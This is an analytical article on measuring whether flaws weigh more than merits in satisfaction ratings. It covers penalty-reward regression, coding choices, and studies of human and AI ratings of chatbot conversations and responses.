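The sum runs over the attributes k. Low_k is 1 if the customer rated attribute k below the middle option, High_k is 1 if they rated it above, and each is 0 otherwise. The constant b₀ is the predicted satisfaction of a customer who found everything as expected. The penalty p_k is usually negative, and its size is the flaw weight. The reward r_k is the merit weight. Suppose b₀ is 4.0, and delivery time has a penalty of −0.8 and a reward of 0.3. If everything else was as expected, the predicted score is 3.2 for a customer whose parcel came late and 4.3 for one whose parcel came early.

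An ordinary regression with one coefficient per attribute can't show whether flaws outweigh merits, because it assumes that every step up or down changes satisfaction by the same amount. Asking about expectations gives the researcher a neutral point, which comparisons between responses don't.

Mittal, Ross and Baldasare (1998), in *The Asymmetric Impact of Negative and Positive Attribute-Level Performance*, found in surveys about health care (4,517 respondents) and cars (9,359 and 13,759) that poor performance on an attribute affected overall satisfaction and intentions to buy again more than good performance on the same attribute did. Samples this large can detect even a slight asymmetry, so a statistically significant result doesn't show that the asymmetry is large. The same respondents also rated both the individual attributes and their overall satisfaction. Someone who is angry about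 a car in general may mark down its brakes too, which makes the brakes look more important than they are.

For some attributes, merits can outweigh flaws. According to Rice Business, poor communication lowers the satisfaction of oil and gas customers more than good communication raises it, but exceeding their expectations on sustainability and social responsibility can raise satisfaction more than falling short lowers it. Averaging over all attributes of AI responses could hide a similar difference, for example if raters penalized errors heavily but hardly minded a lack of humour.

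### How much the coding matters

*Penalty Reward Contrast Analysis (PRCA) for Categorizing Service Components* (Stöcker and Nasseri, 2020) shows that the method's results depend strongly on the researcher's choices. The data came from telephone surveys of an online retailer's customers, 480 in 2011 and 500 in 2013. In the first survey, 319 customers who had ordered by telephone rated that service on a five-point scale. Researchers disagree about which ratings count as low and high, so Stöcker and Nasseri analysed these answers in three ways, all used in earlier studies.

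| Low ratings | High ratings | Penalty | Reward | Size of penalty ÷ reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4, 5 | −0.685 | 0.333 | 2.1 | one-dimensional |
| 1, 2 | 5 | −0.776 | 0.328 | 2.4 | one-dimensional |
| 1 | 5 | −1.260 | 0.344 | 3.7 | attractive |

The labels come from the quality researcher Noriaki Kano. Customers resent a bad *must-be* feature but take a good one for granted. An *attractive* feature pleases them when it is good but doesn't bother them when it is bad. A *one-dimensional* feature pleases them when it is good and bothers them when it is bad.

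As the estimated penalty grows from twice the reward to almost four times, the label changes to one that implies no penalty, because the label depends on statistical significance. Most customers gave high ratings and few gave the lowest, so the penalty of −1.260 is too uncertain to be significant (p = 0.124), and the method treats it as zero. The penalty in the first row is also uncertain. Its p-value of 0.044 implies a standard error of about 0.34, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.35 to −0.02. A penalty no bigger than the reward is well within that range. The three codings agreed on a label for only seven of the 22 services in the 2011 survey.

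The codings also change what counts as neutral. If only 1 is low and only 5 is high, b₀ describes a mixed group who found the service somewhat worse than expected, about as expected or somewhat better. Stöcker and Nasseri prefer to fit a cubic curve to all five ratings, which doesn't require them to put the neutral point in the middle. Their curve for telephone ordering falls by 0.46 between ratings of 3 and 2 and rises by 0.23 between 3 and 4, again a ratio of about two. But someone still has to interpret the curve, and Stöcker and Nasseri first describe this one as a must-be shape, then list the same service as one-dimensional in their results.

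### From ratings to comparisons

A pairwise comparison yields a winner instead of an overall score, so the regression has to predict the chance that response A beats response B. For each attribute, researchers often record whether A is better than B (+1), equal (0) or worse (−1), as Li and colleagues do in a study of choices between chatbot responses. They then fit

log-odds that A wins = Σ w_k·d_k

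where d_k is the code for attribute k and w_k is its weight. This coding forces the flaw weight and the merit weight of an attribute to be equal. Take accuracy alone, and suppose a good response meets a neutral one. The good response is better, so d is +1 and the log-odds are w. Now suppose a neutral response meets a bad one. The neutral response is better, so d is again +1 and the log-odds are again w. The first comparison measures a merit and the second a flaw, but the equation contains a single number for both. More data can't solve this, and neither can coding a good response against a bad one as +2, since the equation would still give each step the same weight.

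Such a regression can show that accuracy matters more than tone, but it can't show whether inaccuracy costs more than extra accuracy earns. To find that out, the researcher has to record the level of each response and not only which of the two was better. The penalty–reward equation then becomes

log-odds that A wins = Σ [r_k·(High_kA − High_kB) + p_k·(Low_kA − Low_kB)]

High_kA is 1 if response A is above neutral on attribute k, and so on. The log-odds that a rater prefers the better response are r (the merit weight) for a good response against a neutral one, −p (the flaw weight) for a neutral response against a bad one, and the sum of these weights for a good response against a bad one. A dataset that contains only good-against-bad pairs can therefore be used to estimate this sum, but not the two weights separately. This is a practical problem because developers who build comparisons from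 ratings may pair the top-scoring response with a much worse one.

The cleanest design starts with one neutral response. The researcher makes an improved copy and a damaged copy, each changing a single attribute by one step, and asks raters to compare each copy with the original. Randomizing the left–right order prevents a habit of choosing the first response from affecting the result.

Suppose the good version beats the neutral one 62% of the time, and the neutral version beats the bad one 74% of the time. The merit weight is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 and the flaw weight is ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05, so the flaw weighs about 2.1 times as much. With equal numbers of both pairs, the +1, 0, −1 coding would combine them into a single 68% win rate for the better response. That would give accuracy a weight of 0.75 in both directions, which is too high for the merit and too low for the flaw.

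A difference like this takes several hundred judgments to establish. If a response wins a share q of n independent comparisons, the standard error of its log-odds is about 1/√(n·q·(1 − q)). With 100 judgments of each pair, the two weights differ by 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.31, so chance could explain the gap. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to 0.15, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The judgments should also cover many different prompts, because 400 people comparing the same three answers about one airport would not show how raters judge answers in general.

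### Results that imitate an asymmetry

Diminishing returns, rather than a special dislike of flaws, may explain even a well-estimated ratio of 2.1. An article in the market-research magazine Quirk's cites a general rule that if each increase in wealth satisfies people less than the previous one, a loss always hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The same reasoning applies to any attribute with diminishing returns.

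Suppose an attribute is rated from 0 to 4, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and adds the square root of its rating to a response's score. A step down from 2 lowers the score by √2 − √1 ≈ 0.41, and a step up from 2 raises it by √3 − √2 ≈ 0.32. The flaw counts about 1.3 times as much as the merit, even though the same formula applies above and below 2. A step down from 3 would also change the score more than a step up.

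A researcher can separate the two explanations by testing all five levels. If value follows the square root of the level, the steps from 0 to 4 are worth 1.00, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, so each is smaller than the one before. If raters apply one rate below the neutral point and a lower rate above it, the steps would be worth, say, 0.41, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.32, with a single drop at 2. Three levels can't distinguish these patterns because they give only one step on each side of the neutral point.

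Other shapes are possible. Mittal and colleagues also found that each further change in an attribute's performance affects overall satisfaction less, a pattern that Stöcker and Nasseri compare to a cube root. A cube root centred on the neutral point is steep in the middle and flat towards both ends, so the second step down from neutral lowers satisfaction much less than the first (0.26 against 1.00). Under the square root, the second step down from 2 lowers it more than the first (1.00 against 0.41). Whether a dangerous error lowers satisfaction much more than a small slip depends on which shape is closer to the truth, and a study of small slips alone couldn't show that.

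Another test could use the design suggested earlier for the effect of rarity, in which one group of raters gets used to good answers and another to poor ones before both judge the same pairs. If raters penalize responses for falling short of what they expect, the level at which the steps get smaller should differ between the groups. If the attribute simply has diminishing returns, the steps should be the same in both groups.

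Faults that occur together can also inflate the flaw weight. Stöcker and Nasseri ran a separate regression for each service, because customers had used different services and no single equation could include them all. Someone who had trouble ordering by telephone may also have received the wrong coat, and the penalty for telephone ordering includes some of the anger about the coat. A response with a wrong date may also contain other mistakes that nobody recorded. If merits cluster less than faults do, the regression will show a negativity asymmetry even when raters weigh each feature evenly. Editing a single attribute avoids this problem, but the researcher has to check that the edit didn't change anything else. Deleting a sentence to make an answer less complete, for example, also shortens it.

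Rating scales can create an asymmetry as well, as in *PatientAgentBench*, if a neutral response already scores close to the maximum.

### How a real asymmetry can disappear

Serious flaws are rare in responses from good chatbots, so a dataset may contain thousands of comparisons that are informative about merits and very few that are informative about flaws. With 20 comparisons between a neutral and a bad response, an estimated flaw weight of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.5, so the true weight could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2. A merit weight of 0.49 could therefore still be larger than the true flaw weight.

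When a flaw is rare, the estimate of its weight can be biased as well as imprecise. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that an unbalanced dataset can make a linear regression rank two criteria in the wrong order, or rank one above the other when they matter equally. Suppose users accept a response only if it is both accurate and polite, so the two criteria matter equally. The dataset has 100 responses that are accurate and polite, 90 that are polite but wrong, and 10 that are accurate but rude. If a researcher predicts acceptance as the sum of a weight for accuracy and a weight for politeness, the best fit gives 0.83 to accuracy and 0.09 to politeness. Rudeness looks almost harmless because the dataset contains so few examples of it. Adding a constant to the equation corrects the weights in this example, but it would not fully correct them if the dataset also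 included responses that were both wrong and rude.

Some studies report how much of the variation in ratings each attribute explains, which depends on how often the attribute occurs as well as on its weight, meaning how much it changes a rating. Suppose a flaw lowers a rating by 2 points and appears in 5% of responses, while a merit raises it by 1 point and appears in half of them. If the two occur independently, each adds its squared weight × share × (1 − share) to the variance of the ratings, where share is the fraction of responses it appears in. That is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19 for the flaw and 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the merit. The merit explains more of the variation even though the flaw changes a rating by twice as much. If the flaw appeared in half of the responses and the merit in 5%, the flaw would explain about 21 times as much as the merit. In studies that use ABC-Eval, which labels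 specific behaviours in chatbot conversations, how well a fault predicts ratings therefore depends partly on how often it occurs. Standardized regression coefficients have the same weakness, since they multiply each weight by how much the attribute varies in the dataset.

Very severe flaws cause a different problem, which is that their weights are hard to estimate. If the neutral response beats the bad one in all 100 comparisons, the estimated flaw weight is infinite, because no finite difference in scores predicts that one response will always win. If it wins 99 times, the weight is 4.6, and if it wins 95 times, the weight is 2.9. A few careless clicks can therefore change the estimated weight of a dangerous error from nine times that of a merit to six times. Milder flaws give more stable estimates but reveal less about the errors that matter most.

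Some surveys about medical treatments have an extreme version of this problem. Respondents look at a single treatment and choose its best and worst features. If the list includes benefits and harms, people will pick a benefit as best and a harm as worst, almost regardless of how much they care about either. *Case 2 best-worst scaling* shows mathematically that this makes the estimated gap between positive and negative attributes infinitely large. In simulations, the method couldn't accurately recover the values the researchers had put in, and with only one positive attribute it couldn't even rank an attribute's levels correctly. Asking raters to name the best and worst thing about an AI response would cause the same problem. Their answers could show which faults they find most striking, but not whether faults outweigh strengths.

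When some raters miss a flaw, its estimated weight shrinks towards zero. A flaw worth 1.0 in log-odds should make a response lose 73% of its comparisons against otherwise equal responses. If only 40% of raters notice the flaw and the others choose at random, the response loses 0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 50% ≈ 59%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.37. A researcher who knows what share of raters noticed the flaw can recover the 73% by subtracting the 30 percentage points that come from guessing and dividing by 0.4. Asking raters what differed between the responses, after they have chosen one, would give a rough estimate of that share. Asking beforehand would encourage them to look for faults, so more of them would notice the flaw than in ordinary use.

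Raters may also notice a change and not care. Stöcker and Nasseri quote a 1983 proposal by Woodruff and colleagues that people have a "zone of indifference" around what they expect, within which they treat performance as normal. A small flaw and a small merit inside this zone would both have a weight of zero, even if raters punished larger flaws severely. If the zone extended further above expectations than below them, a small flaw could count while an equally small merit did not.

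### The shape of reviewers' preferences

Kitch and Shah avoid several of these problems by not choosing a formula in advance. They study evaluators who score several criteria and then give an overall rating, and they assume only that a higher criterion score never lowers the overall rating. Each one-point increase in a criterion score can then change the overall rating by a different amount, and the effect of one criterion can depend on the scores for the others. To avoid fitting noise, their method pulls the estimate towards a linear function, and they choose how strongly by testing predictions on held-out data.

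After testing the method on simulated data, Kitch and Shah applied it to 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, in which travellers had given one to five stars overall and for each of six aspects. They examined how the overall rating changed when one aspect varied and the other five stayed at three stars. Raising service from one star to two made a large difference, but raising it from four to five made almost none. The other aspects they plotted had generally similar curves. The five-star limit probably doesn't explain this, because a hotel with three stars for everything else has room to improve. Low scores therefore reduced the overall rating more than high scores raised it, although steadily diminishing returns would produce much the same pattern.

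A linear model predicted the overall ratings almost as well as the flexible method, which reduced prediction error by only 12%, from 0.245 to 0.217. The reduction was small because most of the error came from differences between travellers that no function of the six scores could explain. However, the flexible method reduced the estimated error in the shape of the preferences by 69%. A researcher who checked only whether a linear model predicted well might miss that bad aspects counted for more than good ones.

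Kitch and Shah then applied the method to peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and add an overall rating. This resembles the absolute rating of an AI response, though the reviewers are researchers judging each other's work. In 27,857 human reviews from 2024, the overall rating rose in a nearly straight line with each criterion when the other two stayed at 2 or 3, the most common scores. If the line is straight, dropping from 3 to 2 on soundness lowers the overall rating as much as climbing from 3 to 4 raises it, so these reviews show no sign that people weigh flaws much more heavily than merits when they combine criterion scores.

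That is weaker evidence than a measured ratio close to 1 would be. Kitch and Shah judged the shape from plots and didn't test whether the steps were equal. They list the possible overall ratings for 2024 as 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, which are unevenly spaced, so a straight line in those numbers may not mean that reviewers' opinions changed in equal steps. The curve also combines thousands of reviewers, and those who punish weaknesses may cancel out those who reward strengths. Reviewers disagreed enough that even the best-fitting function of the criterion scores typically missed by about 1.1 points (a mean squared error of 1.25).

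The pattern was different when OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed the same papers. Each further improvement in presentation raised GPT-4o's overall rating by less than the previous one when the other two criteria were at 2, and by more when they were at 3. GPT-4o used only part of the scale, so these results are based on few points. Still, a researcher who replaced human ratings with GPT-4o's could find that flaws outweigh merits in weak papers and merits outweigh flaws in stronger ones, even though the human ratings show neither.

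Human reviewers for ICLR 2026 didn't combine criterion scores linearly either. Across 75,859 reviews, the linear model predicted overall ratings less accurately than every more flexible version that Kitch and Shah tried. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 if the other criteria were at 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 if they were at 3 or 4. Competition for places could explain some of this. The conference accepted 29% of the papers that received a decision, and a reviewer who is going to reject a paper anyway has little reason to record how poor it is. Raters of AI responses usually don't have an acceptance cutoff.

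One weakness takes three times as much from an otherwise strong paper as one strength adds to an otherwise weak one. This difference comes from the rest of the paper, not from whether the change is good or bad, because a further strength also adds 1.2 to a strong paper. The result is therefore not evidence of a negativity asymmetry. Kitch and Shah averaged the steps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 in this calculation, which removes the comparison that would show any difference between the weights of flaws and merits.

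The dependence between criteria could nevertheless produce negativity dominance, in which a mixture of good and bad parts seems worse than their sum. Suppose two attributes x and y can each be −1, 0 or +1, and the overall score is x + y + 0.5xy. When one attribute is 0, a merit in the other adds 1 and a flaw subtracts 1, so flaws and merits have equal weights. A response with one merit and one flaw scores −0.5, although their separate effects add up to zero. Yet two merits score 2.5 and two flaws score −1.5. Testing one change at a time would therefore show no asymmetry, testing mixed responses would show that flaws dominate, and comparing entirely good responses with entirely bad ones would show that merits count for more.

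The criterion scores may also hide an asymmetry, because reviewers assign them. A reviewer who finds a false proof might lower soundness from 3 to 1, while one who finds an unusually elegant proof might leave it at 3. The false proof would then affect the overall rating far more than the elegant one, even if each point of soundness changed that rating by the same amount. To detect this, a researcher would have to put a known error into one copy of a paper and a comparable improvement into another, then compare both copies' overall ratings with the original's.

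## Do faults predict ratings of chatbot conversations better than strengths?

When the same reviewer scores a paper's soundness and gives its overall rating, the soundness score can hide an asymmetry between how faults and strengths affect that rating. Researchers can reduce this problem by having some people record what a chatbot did and others judge how good the conversation was. Finch, Finch and Choi did this for 400 conversations between students and four chatbots in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022). They recorded both strengths and faults, so we can compare how well each predicts users' ratings.

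### How the study worked

The 46 undergraduates chatted by text about anything they liked. Each conversation had at least 30 messages, about half of them from the bot. The students rated the quality of every conversation from 1 to 5. After every second conversation, they also chose the better of the last two or declared a tie.

Paid workers then read the conversations and answered yes-or-no questions about every message from the bot. This method, called ABC-Eval, has 16 labels, each for one behaviour. In an early trial, for example, a bot called Blender2 told a user that it hadn't been to church in a long time and, in its next message, that it had never been to a church service. Under ABC-Eval, the second message counts as a self-contradiction. Workers practised each labelling task on three conversations with known answers, and only those who made few mistakes on the third could take part.

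Ten of the labels are clearly faults and three are clearly strengths. The other three mark messages in which the bot expresses a preference, talks about its own life or changes the subject, which users may or may not like. Two of the strengths have matching faults. A message can respond well to the user's emotions, respond badly to them or do neither. It can also use a fact correctly, get a fact wrong or contain no facts.

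These matched labels suit penalty–reward analysis well, because messages that show neither behaviour can serve as the neutral point. Finch and colleagues didn't publish the weights that such an analysis would give. They charted how much of the variation in quality each label explains, which depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on its weight. They released their data, so another researcher could estimate the weights.

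### Eight faults and one strength

For each label, Finch and colleagues calculated the share of the bot's messages that showed the behaviour and tested how well it predicted the student's rating. For 184 pairs of conversations, they also tested how well the difference between the two shares predicted which conversation the student preferred. Seven of the 16 labels were not strongly related to quality. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) kept the other nine as the most informative.

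| Kind of label | Among the nine most informative | Not strongly related to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | lack of empathy, commonsense error, incorrect fact, self-contradiction, contradicting the user, repetition, ignoring the user, irrelevance | antisocial message, uninterpretable message |
| Strength | empathy | correct use of facts, following up on what the user said |
| Unclear | none | stating a preference, talking about its own life, changing the subject |

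This is fairly weak evidence that faults matter more, because the list has ten faults and only three strengths. If someone drew nine of those 13 labels at random, at least eight would be faults about 20% of the time. Including the three unclear labels in the draw lowers that to about 2%, but it also counts them as strengths that failed to predict quality.

The list of labels may be uneven because researchers, like other people, distinguish more kinds of bad behaviour than good. Finch and colleagues took many of their labels from an earlier catalogue of chatbot errors. A list with ten kinds of strength, such as humour, tact and surprising ideas, might have produced a more balanced result.

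The matched labels, empathy and lack of empathy, allow a fairer comparison. Both predicted quality, and each added information that the other labels didn't provide. Students therefore seem to have rewarded bots that responded well to their emotions as well as penalizing bots that responded badly. These conversations about feelings provide some evidence that users don't react only to faults.

The evidence on facts is harder to interpret because Finch and colleagues describe incorrect facts in two ways. They list them among the errors with a strong impact when analysing the labels, but later write, when comparing the bots, that invented facts did not prove extremely important. Correct facts were not strongly related to quality. If incorrect facts did matter, accuracy would resemble Kano's must-be features, which matter only when they are missing. If they didn't, neither correct nor incorrect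 facts had much effect.

Students may have missed many of the false statements. Workers were paid $1.96 per conversation to label facts, which is about six minutes of work at the intended rate of $20 an hour. Students typically took about eight minutes to hold the whole conversation, so they are unlikely to have checked facts as carefully as the workers.

### Why most strengths predicted so little

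Most strengths predicted ratings poorly, but not because they varied too little to predict anything. Finch and colleagues also tested whether each label could distinguish between the bots, using 32 conversations per bot. Two strengths that didn't predict quality well, correct use of facts and following up on what the user said, each differed significantly in five of the six possible pairs of bots. Commonsense errors differed significantly in only two pairs.

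Perhaps the labels for strengths were too broad. A message counts as a follow-up if it explores, elaborates on or asks about something the user just said, so a perceptive question and a dull one get the same label. But most of the fault labels apply only if something has gone wrong. Comparing a typical follow-up with a typical self-contradiction may therefore mean comparing a small merit with a large flaw.

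Some results from the same study support this explanation. Workers also rated each bot message from 1 to 5 for proactivity, defined as actively and appropriately moving the conversation along different topics. These ratings had a marked relationship with quality, whereas the yes-or-no label for changing the subject did not. Users apparently valued a change of subject only when the bot did it well. Engagingness ratings for whole conversations also predicted quality. But a 1-to-5 scale covers bad performance as well as good, so these results don't show how much of the relationship came from strengths.

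Differences between the bots could also hide the value of a strength, because the regressions for individual labels included no separate term for which bot the student had talked to. BART-FiD-RAG, a bot that looks up information before it replies, included correct facts in nearly 40% of its messages, about twice the share for the other two bots built on language models. But it came last for overall quality, perhaps for reasons unrelated to facts.

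In an invented example, one bot uses facts in 40% of its messages and averages a rating of 3.0, while another uses them in 20% and averages 3.5. Students like facts, so for either bot, a conversation with 10 percentage points more factual messages gets a rating 0.25 higher. But between the bots, each additional 10 percentage points goes with a rating 0.25 lower. If the share of factual messages varies as much within each bot's conversations as between the bots, the two trends cancel in the combined data, and facts appear unrelated to ratings.

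The same problem can exaggerate the importance of a fault. Blender2 ranked first for overall quality, gave incorrect facts in fewer than 1% of its messages and had the lowest rate of unempathetic replies. If students liked it for its empathy, its accuracy would also seem to predict their ratings. A regression with a term for each bot would avoid both errors by comparing conversations with the same bot, but it would be less precise because some behaviours vary mainly between bots.

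### What the frequencies imply

The faults were generally rarer than the strengths. About 10–20% of messages contained a commonsense error, 10–15% were irrelevant and around 10% ignored the user, while 30–40% responded appropriately to the user's emotions. If a rare fault explains as much of the variation in ratings as a common strength, each instance of the fault must affect ratings more.

We can roughly estimate the size of this difference for empathy. The bots failed to respond appropriately to emotions in 5–15% of messages, so we assume a rate of 10% for lack of empathy, and we assume 35% for empathy. If messages are independent, the variance in the share of a conversation's messages that show a behaviour is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the behaviour's rate. This is 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23 for empathy and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for lack of empathy, so if both had the same weight per message,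 empathy would explain about 2.5 times as much variation in ratings. If they instead explained equal amounts, an unempathetic message would have about √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times the weight of an empathetic one.

That ratio is only an illustration. Messages in a conversation aren't independent, because a bot that has misread a user's mood may go on misreading it. The two behaviours also rarely occur in the same message. A bot that replies kindly when a user mentions a sick parent usually can't be insensitive in that reply, so separate regressions attribute some of each label's effect to the other. Still, the low frequency of faults doesn't undermine the pattern in the table and, if anything, suggests that each fault affected ratings more than the variation it explained would indicate.

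Antisocial messages are an exception because they were too rare to test. Almost none of the four bots' roughly 6,000 messages were insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. The weak relationship between this label and quality therefore doesn't show that users tolerate rudeness. Testing that would require datasets with more rude messages.

The study probably also lacks the worst conversations. Finch and colleagues dropped two other bots after a pilot in which students gave them average ratings of 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5. When a user asked one of these bots what it did for work, it replied that it was sure the user would do great. Leaving them out made sense for comparing good systems, but it removed many of the serious failures that might have affected ratings most.

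### How well people agreed

Errors in the workers' labels make a behaviour look less important than it is. In the simplest model of measurement error, a label with a reliability of 0.5 explains half as much of the variation in ratings as a perfect label would. If workers found it harder to agree on what counts as a follow-up (a strength) than on what counts as a self-contradiction (a fault), follow-ups would predict ratings less well even if users cared about both equally.

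In Finch and colleagues' first trial, annotators were asked to watch for between four and nine labels at once, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. Alpha rose to 0.49 in the second trial, which divided the labels into smaller tasks but also had more highly educated annotators. Among annotators with graduate-level education, it rose less, from 0.39 to 0.50. In the main study, workers agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on ratings or comparisons of broader qualities.

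*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared how four groups judged the same conversations. Agreement on overall quality was low. The students who had held the conversations and the paid workers who read them agreed with an alpha of only 0.23 on quality ratings and 0.16 on choices between two conversations. Alpha among different workers was 0.29 for ratings and 0.47 for choices.

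Predicting the students' own ratings was therefore sensible. Someone who tells a bot about a bad day and gets a cheerful non sequitur may be hurt, while a stranger reading the conversation later may find it funny. Readers' ratings could give a poor estimate of how much the fault mattered to the user, or of how much the user valued a kind reply.

Experience with chatbots also seemed to matter. Finch and colleagues found that three chatbot developers saw larger differences between the bots than the other groups did, probably because the developers gave more extreme ratings when they disagreed with those groups. Experts may give more weight to both strengths and faults, so this doesn't show that they have a stronger negativity asymmetry.

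### From small talk to current assistants

See and Manning (2021) studied user dissatisfaction with a chatbot that generated its replies with a neural network. Finch and colleagues report that See and Manning identified categories of error and estimated how much each affected the quality of a conversation, but did not claim that their results would hold for other chatbots. Such a study can show which errors do the most damage, but it would also have to measure strengths to show whether errors matter more.

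There seems to be no published study of current assistants that labels both faults and strengths and collects ratings from the users themselves. Finch and colleagues chose their bots in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Their version of Blender2 couldn't search the web, and people had written nearly all of the replies that another bot, Emora, could give. The students in their study made small talk, while people now often ask assistants to write code, explain a diagnosis or edit a letter. Factual errors might matter more in some of these tasks than in small talk, since a wrong dose could make medical advice harmful.

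Some faults that predicted ratings in 2021 would now be hard to study because they are less common. Suppose a bot contradicted itself in 7.5% of messages then and a current assistant does so in 0.5%. By the same formula as before, self-contradiction would explain only about a fourteenth as much variation in ratings if its weight stayed the same. Its weight would have to rise nearly fourfold to predict ratings equally well. So even if users react more strongly to rare faults, as the ecological account suggests, this method could make self-contradiction appear less important than it was in 2021.

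A larger study could make up for some of this, but labelling every message is expensive. The original 16 labels cost about $3,400 for 400 conversations. AI models could reduce the cost, but when Finch and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the nine most informative labels in 108 of the conversations, it performed worse than human annotators. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need to check that a model detects strengths as reliably as faults. Otherwise, its mistakes could make users seem to weigh one more heavily than the other when they don't.

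## How much do errors count when people judge written answers?

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to label about 5,200 pairs of responses from the website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which would have been too expensive to label by hand. Users voted on these pairs in 2023. GPT-4-Turbo counted an average of 0.59 severe errors per response, so the results describe how people judged chatbots that often made serious mistakes.

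GPT-4-Turbo scored every response from 0 to 3 on qualities such as clarity, politeness and richness of information. It also counted minor, moderate and severe errors, based on how much each one damaged the response's correctness. Li and colleagues compared the two responses in each pair on 29 properties and used a logistic regression to predict the votes, then repeated this with AI models as the judges. The table shows the predicted chance, averaged over different kinds of task, that a response wins if it has fewer errors of one severity than its rival and matches it on every other property.

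| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of 31 other AI models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

Among users, severe errors had a weight of about 0.53 in log-odds, moderate errors about 0.10 and minor errors roughly zero, so people apparently didn't penalize flaws of every size. The steep rise with severity is consistent with very bad things having a disproportionate effect. But GPT-4-Turbo decided which errors were severe, and because nobody graded merits as small, medium or large, the weight of merits may rise just as steeply.

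### Errors against merits in the same votes

Li and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of ten kinds of task and for unsafe requests. These are, in order, the three properties that helped a response most with users.

| Task | Properties with the largest weights |
|---|---|
| Exam questions | fewer severe errors, step-by-step solution, authoritative tone |
| Knowledge questions | fewer severe errors, length, relevance |
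| Text processing, such as translation | fewer severe errors, meeting the user's constraints, relevance |
| Unsafe requests | fewer severe errors, relevance, meeting constraints |
| Creative writing | novelty, fewer severe errors, meeting constraints |
| Other | novelty, fewer severe errors, relevance |
| Everyday tasks | meeting constraints, novelty, fewer severe errors |
| Chitchat and value judgments | length, friendliness, fewer severe errors |
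| Advice | rich information, length, good formatting |
| Code | novelty, rich information, length |
| Functional writing, such as emails | meeting constraints, authoritative tone, rich information |

Severe errors were among the strongest influences on people's judgments in most tasks, but people who asked for advice or code cared more about length and rich information. For GPT-4-Turbo, having fewer severe errors was the strongest influence in eight of the eleven groups and the second strongest in the other three.

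Some of the apparent merits in the table are the absence of a fault. Li and colleagues recorded a difference in relevance only when one response was completely irrelevant and the other wasn't, so the weight for relevance is a penalty for going off topic. Most readers would also call it a fault to ignore a constraint, such as a word limit. If we count both as faults, faults appear in nine of the eleven rows. Clear merits, such as novelty or friendliness, also appear in nine. If raters in general penalized faults much more than they rewarded merits, faults should have appeared in more rows than merits.

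Raters could still penalize flaws more than they reward merits, because the comparison uses unequal steps. A response with three fewer severe errors than another gets the same code as one with a single fewer error, while a difference in information may be only one point on GPT-4-Turbo's scale. The +1, 0, −1 coding also gives each property only one weight, so it can't separate a reward for an answer rich in information from a penalty for one with little information.

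### Are users really less sensitive than AI models?

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models like GPT-4-Turbo. However, GPT-4-Turbo had also labelled the errors. A mistake entered the data only if GPT-4-Turbo recognized it, so its votes were bound to follow the labels more closely than anyone else's. If a user penalized a real mistake that GPT-4-Turbo had missed, or ignored a correct statement that it had labelled a mistake, the user would look careless in the regression. The last row of the first table supports this explanation, since none of the other 31 models exceeded 65.3% for severe errors, only slightly above the 62.9% for users.

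Four of the paper's authors checked GPT-4-Turbo's error labels for 50 pairs of responses. They agreed with 160 of the 188 errors it had listed, and judged that it had missed at least one error in 10 of the 100 responses. Such labelling mistakes usually make the estimated weight of errors too small. The regression has a similar effect because it pulls all weights towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Li and colleagues also left out ties and votes that both answers were bad, so the data lack many of the pairs in which errors had ruined both responses.

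Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a drop in quality matters more than a rise. They instructed four AI models to display either the three properties that a judge liked most for the task or the three it liked least. Two of the authors acted as human judges and compared 80 answers from each version with reference answers. On average, adding the properties that people liked raised the models' win rate by about 1 percentage point, and adding the ones they disliked lowered it by about 11. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the liked properties raised the win rate by 22 points and the disliked ones lowered it by 1.

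The human results appear to show that people penalize flaws much more than they reward merits, but the two instructions probably didn't change the answers by equal amounts. Developers had already trained these models to give answers that people like, so the models had little room to improve. In nine of the eleven groups, the least-liked properties also included admitting limits, so the second instruction may often have made a model say that it couldn't help. The sample was also small, with each answer out of 80 accounting for 1.25 percentage points.

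### Ten kinds of error and no merits

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had people label the errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four AI models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether each text had any of ten types of error:

- harmful content
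- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. This prevents one annoyed person from marking down both the details and the whole. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, and four types of error had no estimated effect.

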